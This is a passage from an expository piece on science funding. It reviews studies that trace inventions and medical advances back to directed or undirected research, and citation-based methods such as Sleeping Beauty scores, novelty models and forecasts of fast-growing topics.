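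The TRACES researchers chose five civilian inventions: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation, a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. They set no 20-year limit, and some of their events date from the 1850s. They counted events only until each invention first appeared, so they left out later improvements. They called research "nonmission" if it was done for knowledge, without special regard for any application, which is close to what Hindsight's teams meant by undirected.

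About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research, and these nonmission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the invention. The history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use of ferrites in computers in the early 1950s. Nobody in 1895 could have chosen to study crystal chemistry in order to build computer memory, because there were no electronic computers. By the late 1940s, however, an engineer who wanted to store data magnetically could have found a lot of relevant work by asking specialists in magnetic materials.

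Both agencies got results that suited them. The Defense Department wanted efficient development of weapons, and the foundation needed a justification for paying scientists who had no application in mind. Lane (2023), in the *H* chapter of an alphabetical guide to science policy, takes the Defense Department's side and accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight in advance. TRACES left a lot to judgement, since a separate team classified the events for each invention, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's. But we can't tell from an investigator's motives whether the dates are wrong, and differences in the studies' designs could account for much of the disagreement even if everyone was careful.

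### Comroe and Dripps

Hindsight also worried two medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson had said of medical research that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine, and in 1976 they published a study of ten advances in heart and lung medicine, including open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes their method.

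Comroe and Dripps chose ten important medical advances by asking about 40 physicians for suggestions and having another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. With the help of consultants, they then identified 137 bodies of knowledge that doctors had needed to bring those advances to their current state. For open-heart surgery, these included blood groups, anaesthesia, X-ray imaging, drugs that stop blood from clotting, and a machine to pump blood and add oxygen to it. A funder who wanted open-heart surgery and paid only surgeons would have failed to fund much of the research it required.

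They looked at about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as essential. They counted an article as clinically oriented if its authors mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease. Speculation at the end of an article did not count. Even by this generous test, 41 per cent of the essential articles had no clinical aim.

People often quote the same study's higher figure of 62 per cent, which is the share of key articles that reported basic research. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as describe it. A doctor who worked out how a drug lowers patients' blood pressure would therefore have done basic research with a clinical aim. At least 21 per cent of the key articles must have reported such research, since 62 per cent were basic and only 41 per cent had no clinical aim. The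 41 per cent figure is the better one to compare with Hindsight and TRACES.

| | Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 20 military systems | 5 new civilian inventions | 10 medical advances |
| How far back | About 1945, or 1935 for science | To the 1850s in some cases | As far as each advance required |
| What counted as undirected | Research that did not start from a stated problem | Research done without special regard for an application | Articles that mention no clinical interest |
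| Undirected share | 0.3% | About 70% | 41% |

### One history, two answers

An invented example shows how the rules can produce opposite answers. Suppose that a company finishes a hand-held meter in 2020 that tells a nurse whether an infection is bacterial. It replaces a bench-top meter that went on sale in 2000, and ten events led to it:

| Year | Event | Field | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Explanation of the colours of thin metal films | Physics | Undirected |
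| 1958 | Discovery of a sponge protein that clings to bacteria | Marine biology | Undirected |
| 1972 | Structure of the protein | Biochemistry | Undirected |
| 1986 | Proof that a film changes colour when molecules stick to it | Physics | Undirected |
| 1998 | Film coated with the protein to detect infections | Medical engineering | Directed |
| 2006 | Protein that keeps at room temperature | Biochemistry | Directed |
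| 2009 | Smaller light source | Electronics | Directed |
| 2012 | Software that reads faint colours | Computer science | Directed |
| 2015 | Cheaper way to print the film | Materials science | Directed |
| 2018 | Battery that lasts a week | Electronics | Directed |

An investigator following Hindsight's rules would compare the hand-held meter with the bench-top one and count only what was new, which is the five events from 2006 onwards. None of these was undirected. An investigator following the TRACES rules would trace the first meter back as far as possible and count the five events up to 1998, four of which were undirected. Both would classify every event correctly, but their results would differ because they counted different events.

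The rules also change which fields get the credit. Under Hindsight's rules, it goes to biochemistry, electronics, computer science and materials science, and under those of TRACES, to physics, marine biology, biochemistry and medical engineering. Only biochemistry is on both lists, so a ministry that used one list to decide which departments to fund would make very different choices than if it used the other.

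The dates in TRACES allow a rough estimate of how much of the real disagreement with Hindsight comes from the time window alone. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission research, and about 70 per cent of those, or 49, happened more than 20 years before the invention. A 20-year window would leave the other 21, along with between 19 and 30 of the remaining events, depending on how many were development work, which tends to come late. The nonmission share would then fall from 70 per cent to somewhere between 41 and 53 per cent, still more than a hundred times Hindsight's figure for undirected research.

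The rest of the gap must come mainly from the choice of inventions and the definitions. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improvements to existing types of weapon, whereas everything in TRACES was new. The definitions matter because investigators have to decide what a researcher was aiming at. For example, Hindsight's teams classed the development of a new material as technology, but a TRACES team could have called it nonmission research if the chemist had no specific application in mind.

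Researchers who reassessed both studies in 2019 also thought that the choice of inventions explained much of the conflict. They believed that undirected science matters a lot for creating a new kind of device and much less for improving it. They predicted that repeating Hindsight 50 years later would give the same result, but nobody has tested this.

The reassessors also defended the 20-year window. In Hindsight's data, the number of events falls as one goes back more than about five years before a system's development began. They argued that the number should have risen towards the edge of the window if the teams had cut off a large body of relevant research. This isn't very convincing, because directed research made up nearly all of the events, so the decline mostly shows when directed research happened. Undirected research could still have peaked earlier, outside the window, as it did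 in TRACES. The teams also relied partly on people's memories, which would leave out some older events, although the reassessors thought that archives and many interviews had limited this problem.

### Trying to repeat the medical study

A tally is of little use to a funder if another investigator would get a different tally from the same inventions. In 1987 Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, complained that Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their experts or counted the votes. Comroe and Dripps had asked reviewers to pick the key articles independently for 42 topics. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 articles per topic and Comroe and Dripps chose 6.7, but nobody reported how often the two groups chose the same articles.

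Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They sent a questionnaire to 1,758 doctors, nurses and other staff in Britain, and 45 per cent replied. The top three advances were mechanical ventilation, replacement surfactant (a substance that stops the air sacs in the lungs from collapsing) and steroids given to mothers before a premature birth. An office error had listed the steroids twice on the questionnaire, which may have raised their ranking.

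The attempt failed when the team tried to list the knowledge behind each advance. Doctors had known about the steroids for some time, but used them widely only after researchers combined the results of several trials in a meta-analysis, so the statistical method for combining trials was also essential knowledge. Once a list includes statistics, it is hard to justify leaving out engineering or research methods in general, and the list has no obvious end. When the team applied the definition more strictly, every advance seemed to follow the same path from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to the clinic. They also found no systematic, reproducible way to pick the key papers. They concluded that the study by Comroe and Dripps, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

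Researchers used citations to trace five advances back to the research behind them. They collected papers on five advances from 1995 to 1999, took the 5 per cent of cited papers that those papers cited most often, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. Between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic, depending on the advance, and the time lag was about 17 years.

Those figures are far below 62 per cent, but they don't show that the true share is low. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into them. They had changed the medical field and the methods of choosing and classifying papers all at once. Taking the most cited papers at each step could also miss an old laboratory paper that few clinicians cite, even if everything else depends on it. A lag of about 17 years suggests that their citations seldom led back to the older research that Comroe and Dripps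 could include. The failed attempt to repeat the original method is stronger evidence than the new percentages because it shows how much the answer depends on who draws up the list.

### What a tracing can tell a funder

Tracings are more useful for showing how inventions draw on different fields than for measuring each field's share. They show that an important invention usually needs several fields, and that the mix depends on whether people are improving something or creating it. A ministry that wants an existing antibiotic to last longer in storage can reasonably start with the people who make it, but it should expect to need work from more distant fields if it wants a wholly new way to kill bacteria.

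In Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. If medicine is at all similar, much of the undirected research behind a treatment that the ministry wants within ten years has probably been published already. The ministry might then do better to pay people to search other fields for that research than to start new undirected projects that might not finish in time.

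According to the Hindsight teams, officials were wrongly assured before work began on the LANCE missile, the BULLPUP missile and the C-141 aircraft that the necessary science and technology already existed. About 41 per cent of the events that the teams found for LANCE happened after development had started. Designers had extrapolated too optimistically from earlier systems, so they needed new research.

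Experts also misjudged some of the research itself. The teams found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people outside the group of recognised experts. In a sample of these cases, other specialists knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the researcher had to leave the group and find new funding. This suggests that a funder should not rely on one panel of specialists even when it has picked the right field, although the teams looked only at dissenters whose work ended up in a weapon.

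Every tracing starts from successes and omits research that led nowhere, so its counts can't show that a forecaster would have picked the right field. Suppose investigators trace a set of new antibiotics and find 30 events in microbiology and 10 in marine biology. If microbiologists had run 3,000 projects and marine biologists 200, then 5 per cent of the marine biology projects contributed something, against 1 per cent of those in microbiology, even though microbiology had more events. When Chait, Lyons and colleagues revisited Hindsight's approach in 2004–2006, they again chose systems that had reached full production, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter.

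The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) goes further, concluding from case histories that nobody can predict all the types of knowledge that will contribute to a future innovation. One of its examples is green fluorescent protein, which biologists now attach to other proteins to make them visible in living cells. Osamu Shimomura, a chemist, found it in the 1960s because he wanted to know why a jellyfish glowed. A funder looking for a way to watch nerve cells in a mouse would have had no obvious reason to support his work.

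Another of the council's cases points the other way. In 1953 a chemist at Corning, the American glass company, overheated a sheet of glass and found that it bounced when he dropped it. The accident led to a programme on strengthened glass, which Corning shelved in 1971 for lack of a market and revived in 2007 for the iPhone's screen. As with Goodyear's rubber, the source was easier to predict than the accident, since a phone company that needed strong glass would have gone to a glass company. The council chose its cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them whether the jellyfish case or the glass case is more typical.

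A 2019 reassessment of Hindsight suggested collecting data while projects are running, for example by placing observers among the engineers. The observers could record which fields the engineers expected help from, before any help arrived, and could also keep records of projects that failed. The reassessment estimated that Hindsight took about 40 person-years, which would cost around $6 million at 2019 prices, and that a smaller version could follow just one or a few systems.

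## How far results travel between fields

Economists and other researchers have used large databases of papers, patents and grants to measure how often results from one area turn out to be useful in another. These databases include many of the failures that tracings leave out. One famous example of a result that proved useful in another area is the heat-resistant enzyme that made it practical to copy DNA. *Hud Freeze and the discovery that changed the world* (LaFee, 2025) reports that *Nature* put the bacterium that makes this enzyme on a list of seven basic discoveries that changed the world.

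### An enzyme from a hot spring

In the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technician heats DNA to about 95°C to separate its two strands, then cools it so that primers can attach. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. An enzyme called a polymerase then builds a new partner for each strand. Each round can double the number of copies, so 20 rounds can turn one molecule into about a million.

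Kary Mullis thought of PCR in 1983 at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. He and his colleagues first used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but the heat in each round destroyed it, so they had to keep adding fresh enzyme. The enzyme also worked best at 37°C, where the primers often stuck to the wrong parts of the DNA. Henry Erlich, a Cetus scientist, recalls in The Scientist's *A Not-So-Simple Idea* that they were making a lot of DNA they didn't want.

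The solution to both problems came from research unrelated to copying DNA. In 1964 the microbiologist Thomas Brock stopped at Yellowstone National Park during a long car trip and happened upon a ranger's talk beside a hot pool containing algae. He wondered how anything could live there, and the National Science Foundation gave him a three-year grant to study the springs, according to Bates in *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs*. Brock said he wanted "a simple system where one could do basic research in microbial ecology", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 1969 he and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, described *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium they had found living in scalding water.

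In 1976 a master's student published a report on Taq, the DNA polymerase of the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus*. *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* notes that nobody foresaw how famous the enzyme would become. About ten years later, the Cetus team looked for a polymerase that could survive the heat of PCR. They tested several heat-loving species and chose *T. aquaticus*, which they could order from a public culture collection. Purifying the enzyme took three weeks of overtime, according to *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*, a case study of PCR. In *Primer-directed enzymatic amplification of DNA with a thermostable DNA polymerase* (1988), the team reported using Taq to copy stretches of human DNA more than ten million times.

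How predictable this was depends on when one asks. A funder in 1966 who wanted a way to copy DNA had no reason to pay for a study of hot springs. By 1985 the need for a heat-stable polymerase was obvious, and a funder would have known to ask microbiologists. Brock's trip may not have been essential. *The Thermococcales as a model system* notes that other biologists had described organisms from extreme environments before him. Companies also soon sold a similar polymerase from a related bacterium.

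### Citation distance

The economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers (*Science*, 2017). They measured each paper's distance from the nearest patent by counting the citations in the shortest chain between the two.

Suppose a patent on Taq cites the 1976 paper on the enzyme, which cites the 1969 paper on the bacterium, which cites an older survey of hot springs. The enzyme paper is at distance 1, the bacterium paper at distance 2 and the survey at distance 3. If another patent cited the bacterium paper directly, that paper's distance would fall to 1 and the survey's to 2. Ahmadpoor and Jones measured the distance from patents to papers in the same way, so a patent that cites a paper is at distance 1, and a patent that cites no papers but cites that patent is at distance 2.

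They found that 80 per cent of the papers with at least one citation were connected to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents were connected to an earlier paper. Most of the connected papers were two to four steps from a patent, and most of the connected patents were the same distance from a paper. Papers in materials science and computer science tended to be close to a patent, and those in mathematics the farthest away. Jones told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that he would not have expected the 80 per cent figure to be so high.

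The figure is less impressive because citations branch out quickly. If ten papers cite a given paper, ten more cite each of those, and so on without overlap, 1,000 papers are three steps from the first. Even if patents cite only one paper in 100, they will cite about ten of those 1,000, so the first paper is almost sure to be within four steps of a patent. That doesn't mean any inventor needed it. A direct citation is much better evidence of influence, though not proof.

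The number of steps also doesn't measure how far apart two fields are. The imagined chain from hot springs to biotechnology has only two or three steps, while all five papers in a longer chain could be about the same type of battery. The study shows funders that most research with any readers has some connection to technology, but not which research will help with a particular problem.

### Which grants lead to patents

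In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat examined 365,380 grants, nearly all of those awarded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2007. The NIH is the world's largest single funder of life science research.

Scientists with NIH money patented their own discoveries from 8.4 per cent of the grants, and they or their universities had to report those patents to the government. Companies cited papers from 31 per cent of the grants in their own patents. Most of the influence on patents therefore came through published papers that anyone could read, as it did with Taq.

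Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied research, using several measures because people disagree about what these terms mean. They called a grant disease-oriented if software that assigns medical keywords found a disease in the grant's abstract, which was true of half the grants. Companies cited research from 35 per cent of these grants and from 30 per cent of the others. Grants for research on patients did no better than other grants. Among grants not about a disease, research on viruses and bacteria led to patents almost as often as research on more complex organisms.

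This is very different from Project Hindsight, where almost none of the events came from undirected science. One reason is that a grant counts here if a patent simply cites a paper it funded, whereas Hindsight's teams looked for specific advances in a weapon. The NIH also expects most of its research to help medicine eventually, so even its least applied grants may be closer to a use than much of physics. A keyword in an abstract is also a weak guide to what a scientist was trying to do.

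Most of these patents are also far from being breakthroughs. Only about 5 per cent of grants led to a paper cited by a patent on a marketed drug. Research that was not about a disease led to such papers about as often as disease research did, although it seemed to take longer.

Patent citations miss some influences and exaggerate others. They miss tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how to keep a difficult cell culture alive. If a company hires a scientist who learned this on an NIH grant, its patent may cite nothing from that grant. Applicants also cite papers partly to meet legal requirements, and may list some that had no effect on their work. Li and colleagues counted only direct citations, so a patent that cited the 1976 paper on Taq would not count as a use of the paper on the bacterium.

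### What another $10 million does

This evidence doesn't show that the grants caused the patents, because officials and reviewers tend to favour promising areas, which would have interested companies anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by finding areas that received more or less money largely by luck.

The luck comes from the way the NIH chooses grants. Committees that specialise in a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, score and rank the applications. The money comes from separate institutes, most of which specialise in a disease or part of the body. Each institute has to fund its applications in order of their rank within their committees until its budget runs out. An application ranked tenth in a committee with weak applications therefore gets funded before one ranked eleventh in a committee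 with strong applications, even if the eleventh-ranked one is better.

Suppose the cancer institute has ten applications close to the cut-off, each for $2 million, and can afford to fund five. Five are about cell signalling and five are about tumour physiology, so if chance decided, each topic would get 2.5 grants, or $5 million, on average. If cell signalling gets two grants ($4 million) and tumour physiology gets three ($6 million), then cell signalling has a "windfall" of minus $1 million and tumour physiology has a windfall of plus $1 million.

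Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, topic and year between 1980 and 2005, using the 25 applications on each side of every institute's cut-off. They compared areas with similar numbers of applications and similar scores, and checked whether those with bigger windfalls went on to have more patents. Areas with a large windfall one year did not tend to have another the next year, whereas they probably would have if the windfalls reflected how promising an area was.

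The study counted company patents that cited research similar to the work the grants had funded, even if the patents did not cite the funded papers. This tested whether public money had simply replaced company money, in which case total patents would not have risen. The count also captured some of the tacit knowledge that direct citations miss, since a company that hires an NIH-trained scientist may patent more in the same area.

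An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents, though this estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 5.4. A simpler comparison that did not use windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more open to the objection that promising research areas attract more money. The result also depends on how one divides credit for a patent that drew on several research areas. Azoulay and colleagues gave each area a fraction of the patent. For patents that cited NIH research directly, their simpler method gave 2.5 patents per $10 million with shared credit, and 18.4 when every area got full credit.

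The most relevant result for the health ministry is that roughly half the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for others. These figures come from separate calculations and don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7, so they are not exact shares. The simpler comparison gave 2.7 for the intended disease and 2.3 for others. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate than half.

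Much of the benefit of money for infections goes to other diseases, but that is not a reason for the ministry to spend half its money on them. The study covered 17 institutes. If the 2.2 patents were spread evenly over the other 16, $10 million for any one of those would produce about 0.14 patents on infections, compared with 1.4 from $10 million for infections. On that assumption, money for the target disease would be about ten times as useful for that disease as money for another one chosen at random. The real patents were surely not spread so evenly, and some diseases must be better choices than others, but the ministry would have to know which ones.

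Crossing from one disease to another is also a much smaller step than crossing between disciplines. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute that pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who study how tissue regrows, but cell biologists could do both kinds of research. Three of the institutes in the study, including the one for the human genome, weren't dedicated to a particular disease, so some of the apparent crossings may just reflect how the NIH is organised. The ministry can't use these results to estimate how often a treatment for infections will come from physics.

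Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, found that patents with government funding and private owners made up only about 2 per cent of US patents but explained roughly 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and economic growth. This suggests that counting patents understates the value of public research, but it does not help in choosing a field.

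### Papers that wait for decades

People who need a result from a distant field may take a long time to find it. A "Sleeping Beauty" is a paper that gets little attention for years and then many citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched for them among 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences.

Earlier researchers had picked a minimum number of years asleep and a minimum number of citations afterwards, and their results depended on these choices. Ke and colleagues replaced them with a "beauty coefficient", *B*. Let *c*ₜ be the number of citations a paper gets in year *t* after publication, and let *m* be the year in which it gets the most. Draw a straight line from its citations in year 0 to its citations in year *m*. The height of the line in year *t* is

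ℓₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t* / *m*

and the coefficient is the sum, over every year from 0 to *m*, of

(ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

The top of this fraction is the number of citations by which the paper falls short of steady growth. The bottom is the number of citations it got that year, or 1 if it got none, so a shortfall counts for less in years when people were already citing the paper. Here is a paper that reaches its peak of 15 citations in year 5:

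| Year | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Its *B* is 21. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0, and one whose citations rose early and then levelled off would score below 0. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the paper's citations are farthest below the line, which here is year 4.

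In Ke and colleagues' data, the highest score for delayed recognition, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations began rising sharply in 2002. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide ranks second. Its citations began rising sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists can make from graphite oxide. The scores form a continuous range with no gap between these "Sleeping Beauties" and ordinary papers, so Ke and colleagues argue that delayed recognition is not a rare exception.

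A high score does not necessarily mean that a paper became important, because the formula gives so much weight to a long period with few or no citations that a modest rise afterwards is enough. A paper with no citations for 49 years and 13 in its fiftieth would score 318.5, just enough to put it among the top 1,000 of the 22 million.

Papers that are neglected for years seem to get much of their later attention from other disciplines. For about 80 per cent of the top 1,000 papers ranked by delayed recognition, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, a much higher proportion than for ordinary papers. Three papers from the journal *Physical Review* were among the top 15 in all of science, but did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from physics journals. One of them, from 1939, gives a formula for measuring tiny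 crystals with X-rays.

Many of the neglected papers came from physics, chemistry, mathematics and statistics. This is partly because some of these fields publish a lot, and Ke and colleagues did not adjust each field's share of the top papers for its size. It is harder to tell which disciplines rediscover the papers, because the 80 per cent figure combines all outside disciplines. Network science, the study of how things are connected, played a part in two cases that Ke and colleagues examined closely. One was a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary about a karate club that split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until researchers began using the club's friendships to test programs that find groups in networks.

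The disciplines in these figures are categories of journals, and some are closely related. Internal medicine and surgery are separate categories, for example, so when a paper in a surgery journal cites one in an internal medicine journal, the citation counts as interdisciplinary.

The bigger difficulty for a funder is that nobody can recognise a Sleeping Beauty until researchers start citing it. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which used fixed thresholds, estimated that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of becoming one. If the ministry paid people to read 10,000 neglected papers, it could expect about ten to become important to somebody, and perhaps none to help against infections.

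## Statistical models of expected and surprising research

An unusual combination of topics is visible on the day a paper appears, whereas a Sleeping Beauty can't be recognized until its citations arrive. If unusual papers succeed more often than others, funders could look for these combinations. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, tested this on about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They built a model that estimates how likely researchers are to combine any set of topics, then checked whether the least likely combinations got more citations.

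They described each paper by its contents and its contexts. The contents are its keywords, which for the biomedical papers were diseases, chemicals and methods. The contexts are the journals it cites, which show the disciplines it draws on. For patents, they used technology classes instead of journals. A paper can be ordinary in one way and unusual in the other. For example, a 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases, which became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time, cites a very unusual mix of journals but has ordinary keywords.

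### How the novelty score works

The model gives each topic a popularity weight and a list of memberships in hidden dimensions. The memberships add up to 1. A computer adjusts them to make the combinations that researchers have already published as likely as possible. The resulting dimensions resemble scientific fields, although nobody chose them beforehand.

Take two topics with memberships (*a*₁, *a*₂) and (*b*₁, *b*₂) and popularity weights *r* and *s*. The number of papers that the model predicts will combine them next year is

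(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) × *r* × *s*

The sum in brackets is the probability that both topics belong to the same dimension. With more topics, each product has more factors, and with more dimensions, the sum has more terms. The novelty score is minus the natural logarithm of the sum:

novelty = −ln(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)

| Memberships | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Sum | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
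| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

If the popularity weights are 4 and 5 in both rows, the model predicts about 15 papers on the similar pair and between three and four on the dissimilar one. The novelty score excludes the weights, so two obscure topics from the same field don't look surprising just because few people study them.

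Shi and Evans trained the model on all years up to a certain date and tested it on the next year's papers. It was very good at telling real combinations of keywords from random ones, with an AUC of 0.98 for biomedicine, 0.97 for physics and 0.95 for patents. For cited journals and technology classes, the AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. But this is a fairly easy test, since a random set of medical keywords might contain terms as unrelated as a bone disease, an industrial solvent and a hearing test. They point out that they did not measure how well the model could predict all the papers published.

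### Surprise and citations

Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most cited 10 per cent of papers from its year. They scored only papers from 2000 or earlier, to leave time for citations to build up. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising mix of journals were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were extremely surprising in both ways were hits, about five times the rate for random papers.

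Surprising papers make up only a small share of all hits. Shi and Evans sorted papers into 30 equal groups by each score, and the two scores are almost uncorrelated, so only about one paper in 900 should be in the top group for both. If half of those papers are hits, they make up about 0.6 per cent of all hits.

The formula may also exaggerate the link between surprise and citations. Adding a journal to a paper's references can raise its score but never lower it, so papers with long reference lists tend to score higher. If long papers also get more citations for other reasons, some of the apparent benefit of surprise is due to length unless the analysis controls for it.

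The result also depends on what counts as success. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had surprising keywords, but their mix of journals was less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suggest this is because disciplines award prizes and tend to undervalue work that crosses their boundaries.

An earlier study, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), examined which earlier work was combined in each of 17.9 million papers from all fields. The papers with the highest impact drew mainly on very conventional combinations but added a few unusual ones, and papers of this type were twice as likely to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to add something unusual to familiar material. Most science is conventional, according to a later chapter, *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, which reports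 that the typical pairing of earlier work was rarer than chance would produce in fewer than 4 per cent of papers from the 1980s and 1990s.

The two studies agree more than they seem to, because both count a mostly conventional paper with one element from outside as surprising. Under Shi and Evans's formula, four topics that all have memberships (0.9, 0.1) score 0.42 together. Replacing one of them with a topic at (0.1, 0.9) raises the score to 2.61, although the other three still belong together. The studies differ over papers that are unusual throughout. Replacing a second topic raises the score to 4.12, and Shi and Evans found that the chance of a hit kept rising with the score, whereas Uzzi and colleagues found an advantage in a conventional base.

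Influential journals may explain part of Uzzi and colleagues' result. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) report in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* that when two of them repeated the analysis, most of the extra citations came from a fairly small number of extremely influential journals.

### Scientists who publish in a distant field

Shi and Evans also looked at where surprising papers come from, which is closer to what the health ministry wants to know. They measured how unusual a mix of journals each author had published in, and how unusual the whole team's mix was. They also measured the distance, which they called an expedition, between the authors' past journals and the new paper's journal. To calculate it, they subtracted the sum in the formula above from 1 for each past journal and averaged the results. For authors who have published only in a journal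 at (0.9, 0.1), a paper in a journal at (0.8, 0.2) is an expedition of 0.26, and one in a journal at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.82.

Biomedical papers with the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Unusual careers and mixed teams made less difference. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but long expeditions were not significantly linked with success among patents, perhaps because inventors often cross between areas. Shi and Evans conclude that the most surprising successes usually happen when scientists apply an approach from their own field to a problem that a distant audience cares about.

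This suggests that a treatment for infections might come from outside microbiology, but the evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The expedition score uses only the names of journals, so it can't show which field's problem the paper solved or where its method came from. Editors may also be harder on outsiders, in which case the outsiders who get into a distant field's journals will be unusually good. Shi and Evans themselves expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on peer reviewers' scepticism of unusual work. Even if expeditions cause breakthroughs, the ministry would still have to decide whether to invite physicists, chemists or computer scientists.

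### Why a high score does not pick winners

Shi and Evans's results are fairly good evidence that successful papers are improbable combinations more often than one would expect by chance. Predicting which improbable combination will succeed is much harder. The patents in their data have 158,073 detailed subject codes, which can form about 12.5 billion pairs, but there are only 6.5 million patents. Nearly all the unused pairs would look improbable, and most are presumably useless.

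Even among published papers, selecting for high novelty scores leaves a long list of possible breakthroughs. The 1985 paper that introduced Fura-2, a fluorescent dye that binds to calcium, has more than 16,000 citations and was in the 99th percentile for both kinds of novelty. If the two scores were uncorrelated, about 1,000 of the ten million biomedical papers would be in the top 1 per cent for both. About half of those would be hits by Shi and Evans's definition, but very few would be comparable to the Fura-2 paper.

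The bigger problem is that the data contain only papers that passed peer review. Suppose that scientists start 10,000 ordinary projects and 10,000 improbable ones, and that most of the improbable ones fail before anyone publishes them:

| | Ordinary | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers published | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Highly cited papers | 800 | 400 |
| Hits per 100 papers | 10 | 40 |
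| Hits per 100 projects | 8 | 4 |

In a hypothetical example, published papers with improbable combinations are four times as likely to succeed as ordinary ones, but a funder would get twice as many hits by paying for ordinary projects. The real numbers might still favour improbable projects. Shi and Evans would like to test their model on papers rejected in peer review, but these are unavailable for most fields.

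The model's forecasts don't solve this problem either. They work well for ordinary research, but a surprising paper is by definition one the model gave a low probability.

### Forecasts of fast-growing topics

Other researchers have tried to alert funders and governments to important work in advance. From 2011 to 2017, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FUSE that searched papers and patents in English and Chinese to find emerging technologies two to five years ahead. According to Klavans and colleagues, one of whom was the programme's founding manager, the main difficulty was deciding how to measure success. Teams compared their rankings of topics with experts' opinions, and their rankings of technical terms with how often people later used those terms. Small topics caused trouble because only four new papers triple the size of a topic that had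 two. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the training data.

Klavans and colleagues adopted a standard that they compare with forecasting major storms three days ahead, where about one warning in three is right and forecasters miss about half the storms. Suppose 100 topics take off, and a system with that accuracy flags 150, 50 of them correctly. Its "critical success index" is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, which is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25 per cent.

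They then applied this standard to all of science. Using citations, they sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, each working on a narrow problem. They tried to predict which communities would grow exceptionally over the next three years, meaning their share of the world's papers would rise by more than 8 per cent a year from its previous peak. The forecast combined four signs: how recently the community's share had peaked, how new its papers were, whether its references were getting newer, and how many of its papers were in 250 top journals.

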